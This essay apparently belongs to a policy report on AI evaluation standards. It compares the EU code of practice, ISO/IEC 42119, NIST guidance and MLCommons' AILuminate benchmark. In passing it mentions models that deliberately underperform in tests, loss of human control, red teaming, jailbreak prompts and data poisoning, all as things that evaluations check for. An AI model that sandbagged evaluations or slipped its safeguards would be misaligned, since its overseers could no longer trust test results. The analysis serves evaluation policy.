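The comparison is too favourable to the code, because work on the code started from a finished law, whereas JTC 21 had to start from a proposal. The AI Office also provided dedicated staff for the code, and its chairs had a single project to finish. Counting from the revised request of June 2025, JTC 21's quality management standard took only 13 months, although the committee had years of earlier work to draw on.

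Still, the chairs' power to decide probably saved a lot of time. They had no product to sell, and no developer could veto the text. NIST's choice of an encryption standard was similar in this respect, but NIST could ask cryptographers to try to break the candidates, while the chairs had no comparable test.

### What the code says about evaluation

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with dangerous capabilities, and it applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". This chapter lists four risks that developers must always assess: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

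Developers that sign this chapter commit to evaluations that are at least state of the art. They can use question sets, practical tasks, attempts to break the model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The evaluations must be rigorous, which means that results must reflect the model rather than a fault in the test (internal validity), be informative about behaviour outside the test (external validity), and be reproducible by others.

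The code also covers how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, which the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes found could change a score considerably. Developers must try to bring out as much ability as a realistic attacker could, so they cannot report that a model is harmless after testing it with a casual prompt. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.

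Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the developer has searched early enough and cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception allows for a real shortage of evaluators, but it also gives the developer some influence over whether outside testing happens, because the developer sets the terms on which evaluators would work.

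Before releasing a model, the developer gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks, its evaluations and why the developer considers it safe enough. The public receives a summary at most.

### What the code gave up

The code does not require a specific benchmark, number of test runs or maximum score. Developers define their own risk levels, say which they consider acceptable, and explain why. The code is strongest on reporting, sets principles for the measurement procedure, and leaves the test content and pass threshold to the developer.

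This vagueness has helped the code last. "State of the art" refers to the best methods of the day, so the chairs did not have to rewrite the code when METR's original tasks became too easy. But two developers can both follow the code and produce results that nobody can compare. A regulator that doubts an evaluation also has to argue about what the state of the art was, which is harder than pointing to a step the developer missed.

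The code also differs from harmonised standards in how companies consent to it. Objectors in a standards body can vote against a text, but once the Commission cites it, their objections no longer affect its legal status. With the code, each company decides whether to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act, but they have to find their own way to demonstrate compliance.

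Although the chairs were independent, Corporate Europe Observatory complained about influence in this process too, because the model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Those meetings were arguably necessary, since only the developers knew in detail how they tested their models, but other participants did not have the same opportunity to argue for their positions.

Marta Ziosi, one of the code's vice-chairs, wrote the interview study on AI standards with Huw Roberts. They propose letting governments and consortia write the detailed specifications for advanced AI, which is close to how the code was written. Ziosi had first-hand knowledge of the subject, but also a reason to view that approach favourably.

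Under the Act, the code is an interim measure until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Judging by JTC 21's record, a request made now might not produce a cited standard before 2030. A developer that follows the code will therefore have no presumption of conformity for years. The AI Office, which began enforcing these rules in August 2026, will have to judge individual evaluations for itself.

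### The October 2026 proposal for faster standards

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the regulation would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clarify when it can use common specifications instead. Companies could use interim outputs to support claims of conformity, and other standards organisations could contribute.

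Interim outputs could help most with AI, as long as each has a settled core, like the part of the 802.11n draft that the Wi-Fi Alliance certified. An interim standard should carry less legal weight than a finished one, because a presumption of conformity based on a faulty test would make it harder for authorities to act against a dangerous system.

Opening the system to other organisations could let the Commission use existing specifications, as the cable operators did when they adapted a modem already on sale. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, and says the present system has adapted too little to fast-moving technology, particularly software. The proposal also contains new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, which could settle much of the dispute over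 JTC 21 if they cover experts' employers and clients.

The Commission says the changes would increase small firms' representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). But SMEunited, an association of small businesses, warns in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation, when they also need standards to compete.

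Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so it is unlikely to speed up the standards that JTC 21 is writing now. Its main target would not have helped either. EN 18286 took 41 months from the Commission's first request to its citation in the Official Journal, which is already less than four years but was still too late for the date in the original Act.

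## AI testing standards at ISO, NIST and MLCommons

The EU's first AI standard requires companies to have testing procedures but doesn't specify the tests. Three other organisations work more directly on how to test. SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, is writing an international series on AI testing. NIST publishes guidance and drafts texts that standards bodies can use in their own standards. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, has built AILuminate, a test that grades chatbots on safety.

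MLCommons also proposes that ISO set general requirements, which change slowly, while a consortium keeps the tests up to date. Roberts and Ziosi recommend something similar.

### Four parts of ISO/IEC 42119

In June 2026, ISO's list of SC 42 projects included four parts of the testing series. All four are technical specifications, which ISO uses for subjects still under development. Unlike full international standards, they do not have to pass a 12-week enquiry vote.

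| Part | Subject | Start | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing | Proposal, January 2022 | Published, November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Proposal, July 2022 | Second final draft, February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Project registered, April 2025 | Still at registration stage, August 2026 |
| 8 | Generative AI that answers in text | Project registered, September 2025 | Still at registration stage, June 2026 |

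Part 2 seems to have started under a different number, since AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831* lists a January 2022 proposal on the same subject. ISO published the finished text about 46 months later. It is 34 pages long and costs 159 Swiss francs.

ISO/IEC 42119-2 applies an existing series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. A tester starts with the system's risks and chooses tests to match. For instance, a hospital that fears a diagnostic model was trained on unrepresentative records would check the data as well as the model's answers. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by SGS, a company that sells testing services, describes Part 2 as an overview that prepares for more specialised guidance. Two laboratories could follow Part 2 faithfully and still run different tests, because it covers how to choose them.

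Part 3 covers three ways of checking a system that complement ordinary testing. Formal methods prove mathematically that a system always has a given property. Simulation runs a system, such as a self-driving car, in an artificial world. Evaluation measures performance statistically, including with benchmarks.

The draft *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* (iTeh Standards, 2025) has about seven pages on formal methods and one on evaluation, according to its contents list. Another two pages cover benchmarking, in an annex that sets no requirements. This emphasis on formal methods suits a braking system better than a chatbot, because nobody can write a formula for what counts as a harmful answer.

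Part 3 has also been slow. It was proposed in July 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 17847*, and registered that November, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 17847*. The final draft went to an eight-week vote in July 2025 and back to the committee in October. In late 2025 MLCommons announced that Parts 2 and 3 had reached the publication stage, but only Part 2 was published. *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2*, from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), dates a second final draft to February 2026. ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2:2026* (2026) still offered that draft for sale in August, 49 months after the proposal.

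Part 7 covers red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, as an attacker would. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the document will define terms, explain how to plan and carry out an attack, and set out how to report the findings. The guidance is meant to be "technology-agnostic" and apply to every type of AI, so it probably can't go far into the techniques for any one type. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* from DIN, the German standards institute, still listed the project as an approved work item sixteen months after it was registered.

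### A test standard without numbers

Part 8 comes closest to the work of the AI safety institutes. Singapore proposed it, drawing on testing tools it had already developed, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. Voting on the proposal ended in June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, and the project started in September, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. SC 42 discussed it in April 2026 at a meeting in Singapore attended by more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). ISO reports that a working group has prepared a draft.

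The document will cover benchmarking and red teaming. A benchmark gives a system fixed prompts and scores the answers by a set rule, whereas a red team changes its approach after each answer, which makes its results harder to repeat. The proposal in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts, so it leaves out attacks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data.

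Singapore wants laboratories to produce reproducible, comparable results, but the proposal describes a "qualitative, objective-driven" document that will not give figures such as a minimum number of prompts. If a model fails on 1 per cent of prompts, a laboratory that tries 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failures, while one that tries 5,000 will almost certainly see some. If both laboratories could claim to follow the standard, a customer would learn little from that claim about how thoroughly the model had been tested.

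The right number of prompts depends on how rare a failure the tester needs to find, which differs between a shopping assistant and a model with advanced knowledge of biology, so there is good reason to avoid a fixed minimum. The committee could instead require testers to state the lowest failure rate their test could reliably detect. This rule would suit any system and would not go out of date as models improved.

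None of the project titles on ISO's June list mentions dangerous capabilities. Even SC 42's amendment adding generative AI to its 2022 vocabulary was still unpublished three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, though it had finished its enquiry vote.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to shorten the early stages of this process. In spring 2025 it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are complete texts that a standards body can use as a starting point. NIST staff choose a topic, publish an outline, collect public comments, and write a draft. They then submit it to a standards body, whose members can change it as they like.

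Two of the topics, AI testing and the documentation of datasets and models, reached the outline stage in 2025. NIST published the testing outline in July, about four months after announcing the project, and took comments until 12 September. The comment period gave people who could not spend years in committee meetings a chance to influence the text early.

Part 3 gives an idea of how much time a full draft might save. It took 36 months to go from proposal to first final draft. The formal steps for such a document take at least six and a half months or so: a 12-week vote on the proposal, eight weeks of comments and an eight-week final vote. Most of the remaining time was presumably spent writing, arguing and waiting for meetings, and a good first draft could reduce it. A zero draft cannot shorten the votes, and it will not save much time if members dispute its approach and rewrite it.

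The draft's contents also matter. The committee for Category 6 cable had its performance limits within nine months, then spent four more years mostly on measurement. A zero draft that only listed good testing principles would leave AI committees with the same measurement problem. NIST could contribute more by having several laboratories try a procedure first and submitting their results with the draft.

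Whoever writes the first draft also influences which questions the committee discusses. NIST is a better author than an AI developer because it has no AI product to sell. But it is part of the US government, so members from other countries may not see it as neutral.

### American guidance on testing

NIST also writes guidance that does not need a standards body's approval. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. On 24 November the centre, now abbreviated CAISSI, asked for comments on another draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" appears to stand for "super intelligence", now the title of NIST's main page on AI.

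Uplift is the extra ability that people get from using an AI system. In its simplest form,

uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀,

where *p*₁ is the success rate of people who have the system's help and *p*₀ is the rate of similar people who do not. An uplift study therefore measures something that a benchmark cannot. A model may answer exam questions about a virus perfectly and still be little use to a novice at a laboratory bench.

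The difficulty is that people vary a lot, so a study needs many of them. With the usual statistical settings (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed in each group is roughly

7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 200 people in each group. A study with 20 in each would usually miss it, and a developer could then truthfully report no significant uplift. The result also depends on whether the comparison group may use a search engine, how much training participants get, and how long they have. Guidance that required testers to report these choices would be useful even if it did not dictate them.

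NIST can also test models itself. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that a service launched in July grades models on data not otherwise available, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions.

Other parts of the government have been less open. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models on 3 August 2026. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check how strict the framework is or whether it follows NIST's public guidance.

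The United States also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice document in July 2026, about 20 months after the network first met. The network's ten members agreed on a text in less than half the time SC 42 spent on Part 2. They had less to disagree about because they are all public institutes with similar jobs, and no product has to comply with what they write.

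### Measuring whether a standard does any good

Standards bodies rarely check whether their standards achieve anything. They can count certified products or laboratories accredited for a test, but these figures measure how widely a standard is used, not whether it works. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) sketches a better method. NIST published the report, but a contractor wrote it, and it does not necessarily reflect the agency's views.

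Lane starts with what evaluators of social programmes call a theory of change. The people who want a standard write down its goals, the results that would show progress towards them, and how they expect the committee's work to produce those results. They do this first so that somebody can collect the right data before the standard appears.

The evaluator then has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the standard. A simple comparison of before and after will not do, because AI systems change anyway. One solution is to compare the change among companies that use the standard with the change among similar companies that do not:

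effect = (after − before, with the standard) − (after − before, without it).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies using a testing standard cut their chatbots' harmful answers from 20 per thousand to 8, while other companies cut theirs from 20 to 12. The standard would be credited with a reduction of 4 per thousand, because a reduction of 8 would probably have happened without it.

Lane warns that companies that adopt a voluntary standard may differ from those that don't. If careful companies adopt it first and would have improved faster anyway, comparing them with the rest will overstate the standard's effect. With AI, the comparison could also understate the effect, because most deployments rely on the same three companies' models. If one of those companies improved its model to meet a standard, its customers would benefit whether or not they had adopted the standard themselves,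 and the comparison could show no effect even though the standard had worked.

Nobody has yet applied Lane's method to an AI standard. Catastrophes are too rare for the method to show whether a standard had prevented one, but an evaluator could measure an earlier step, such as whether laboratories' results for the same model agree more closely once they follow the same procedure. The EU's timetable might also provide a comparison, because stand-alone high-risk systems must comply eight months before those built into regulated products.

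*Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024) used reducing bias as an example of something to measure. In the version NIST published 14 months later, the example was reducing "systematic errors". The US government had changed between the two versions, although Lane does not give that as the reason.

### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate specifies what Part 8 leaves open, including the prompts, the method of marking and the meaning of each grade. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which tests whether a general-purpose chatbot gives unacceptable answers to prompts in 12 categories:

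- **Physical hazards:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Nonphysical hazards:** nonviolent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Hazards that depend on context:** sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice.

An assessment standard defines each hazard and which answers count as violations. Developers can use about 12,000 practice prompts, and MLCommons keeps a similar number hidden for the official test. A system that does much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones has probably been trained on the practice set.

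The tester sends each prompt to the chatbot once and records the answer. Several language models trained to decide whether answers violate the assessment standard then evaluate it. People check a small percentage of the decisions. MLCommons compares the chatbot's share of violating answers with that of a reference system built from small models that anyone can download.

| Grade | Share of answers that violate the standard |
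|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1 per cent |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |

Grading against other systems lets MLCommons raise the standard as chatbots improve. If the reference system's share fell from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, a chatbot that stayed at 2 per cent would drop from Good to Fair. But the grade does not show whether the risk is acceptable. If all chatbots were bad at refusing dangerous requests, an average one would still be Good. Only the top grade has a fixed limit, and none of the systems MLCommons graded at launch reached it.

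The automated graders' mistakes may be one reason. Suppose a chatbot's true share of violating answers is *r*, the graders catch a proportion *s* of them, and they wrongly condemn a proportion *f* of the acceptable answers. The share they report is

*v* = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*.

With *s* at 90 per cent and *f* at 1 per cent, a perfect chatbot would appear to violate the standard 1 per cent of the time, ten times the limit for Excellent. The errors also push grades towards the middle. A chatbot with a true share of 0.5 per cent has a quarter of the violations of a reference system at 2 per cent, which should earn it Very Good. The measured shares would be 1.4 per cent for the chatbot and 2.8 per cent for the reference, a ratio of 0.52, so the chatbot would be graded only Good. These error rates are illustrative, but the example shows why a benchmark's published results should include its graders'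 error rates.

### What the grade covers

Version 1.0 tests single exchanges in American English. Ghosh and colleagues say that it therefore misses hazards that build up over a longer conversation, and that no evaluation can guarantee safety. MLCommons later added a French version and in October 2025 published a draft test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

AILuminate's prompts about weapons test whether a chatbot refuses to help, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures how much help it could give. Because the AILuminate grade does not depend on expertise, a weak model could get a bad grade for giving useless instructions that pose little danger. An expert model could also get a good grade by refusing every direct request, even if it would comply after ten minutes of persuasion.

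MLCommons reached version 1.0 quickly, in a little over 13 months. It announced the working group in October 2023, published a trial version in April 2024 and launched version 1.0 that December. Like the cable operators with their first modem specification, it saved time by leaving difficult features for later.

### Who writes AILuminate

Anyone could join the working group, which had eight volunteer-led teams and made design decisions by consensus. MLCommons' contractors made most business and infrastructure decisions. MLCommons is a business association under American tax law and says it has more than 125 fee-paying members. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit set up by Singapore's government, also supported the project.

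The paper's authors include employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, and one of the three chairs worked at Google. AI developers therefore helped design a test used to grade their own products. The authors also include many academics and an official from the European Commission's AI Office. No author listed OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

This resembles the Category 6 committee, whose members sold the cable they were setting standards for. MLCommons at least lists every author's employer, which the European AI committee does not do for its experts. But developers could still argue for narrow definitions of a hazard, and outsiders cannot tell from the final definitions who argued for what.

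### Speed, precision, openness and use

| | ISO/IEC 42119 | NIST | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 46 months for Part 2 | About 4 months to the outline of a testing standard | 13 months to version 1.0 |
| Precision | General methods | Advice on particular kinds of test | Set prompts, graders and grades |
| Who can contribute | Experts sent by national bodies | Anyone, by commenting | Anyone, by joining the working group |
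| What the public can read | Finished text, for a fee | Drafts and guidance, free | Method and sample prompts, with the official prompts hidden |

The speeds are not directly comparable. An outline takes much less work than a finished document, and Part 2 applies to every kind of AI, while AILuminate began with one kind of conversation in one language. But this difference in scope does not fully explain the 33-month gap between Part 2 and AILuminate. MLCommons did not need approval from national bodies, and its members could fix mistakes in the next version.

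None of the three gives a company the legal protection of an EU harmonised standard. Their influence depends on whether governments, customers and insurers rely on them. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments recognise effective private standards in their purchasing rules and regulatory guidance, and that industry bodies set up accreditation for outside auditors. AILuminate would be easier to write into a contract than Part 2, because a buyer can ask for a grade. NIST's guidance could help the buyer judge whether to trust that grade.

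### Slow requirements and fast tests

MLCommons argues that ISO should set the objectives and benchmark organisations should turn them into measurements, which can change as quickly as the technology. The cable and Wi-Fi industries divided the work in a similar way. The IEEE wrote the 802.11n standard, and the Wi-Fi Alliance decided which parts to test and when to start. This arrangement makes sense for AI because a committee that takes four years to write a standard cannot keep a list of prompts up to date.

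But the order of events is the reverse of the one in the proposal. AILuminate has been in use since December 2024, while Part 8, which should explain what makes a good benchmark, is still an early draft. If Part 8 took as long as Part 2, ISO would publish it in 2029. ISO would therefore be writing general requirements for tests that already existed. This need not be a weakness, since the TIA's cable categories began as a distributor's grades, but it gives the owners of existing tests a strong interest in what the requirements are.

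MLCommons is helping to write ISO's Part 8, and Part 2 and the draft of Part 3 already cite its benchmarks as examples. Singapore, which proposed Part 8, also set up the foundation that supports MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark. People who have built a large benchmark have knowledge that a committee needs, but they could also, without any bad intent, come to define a good benchmark as one that resembles theirs. SC 42 could guard against this by checking the draft of Part 8 against very different evaluations, such as METR's long software tasks and uplift studies with human volunteers.

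Updates to AILuminate would also pose a problem for any ISO standard that required it. In ISO documents, a dated reference to another text means the edition named, and an undated one means the latest edition. If a standard required a dated version of AILuminate, companies would have to keep using that version after it had become too easy. With an undated reference, they would move to each new version automatically, but MLCommons could then change the standard's requirements without a vote by the countries that had approved it.

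As a sensible compromise, ISO could set conditions that every new version of a test must meet. The benchmark's owner might have to publish the graders' error rates, have a second laboratory repeat the results, and replace the hidden prompts on a schedule. These conditions would need to be specific enough for a bad benchmark to fail them. If ISO set only broad objectives, a developer could choose whichever compliant test gave it the best grade.

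MLCommons cites the New Car Assessment Program, which publishes crash-test ratings, as an example of what good testing can achieve. In one large market, the share of cars with five-star ratings rose from almost zero to more than 86 per cent over several decades. But in the United States a federal safety agency runs the programme and obtains the cars itself. The equivalent for AI would be a public institute that ran the official version of a consortium's test, or at least checked a sample of the grades.

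The division of labour also leaves out the most dangerous capabilities. When WEP failed, the IEEE had written a weak security standard and the certifiers had tested only whether products connected. SC 42 and MLCommons could leave a similar gap, since ISO has no project with dangerous capabilities in its title and AILuminate tests whether models refuse harmful requests, not what they can do. An open working group is a poor place to keep hazardous biology questions. Government institutes are better suited to hold them, and ISO's general conditions could apply to their tests too.
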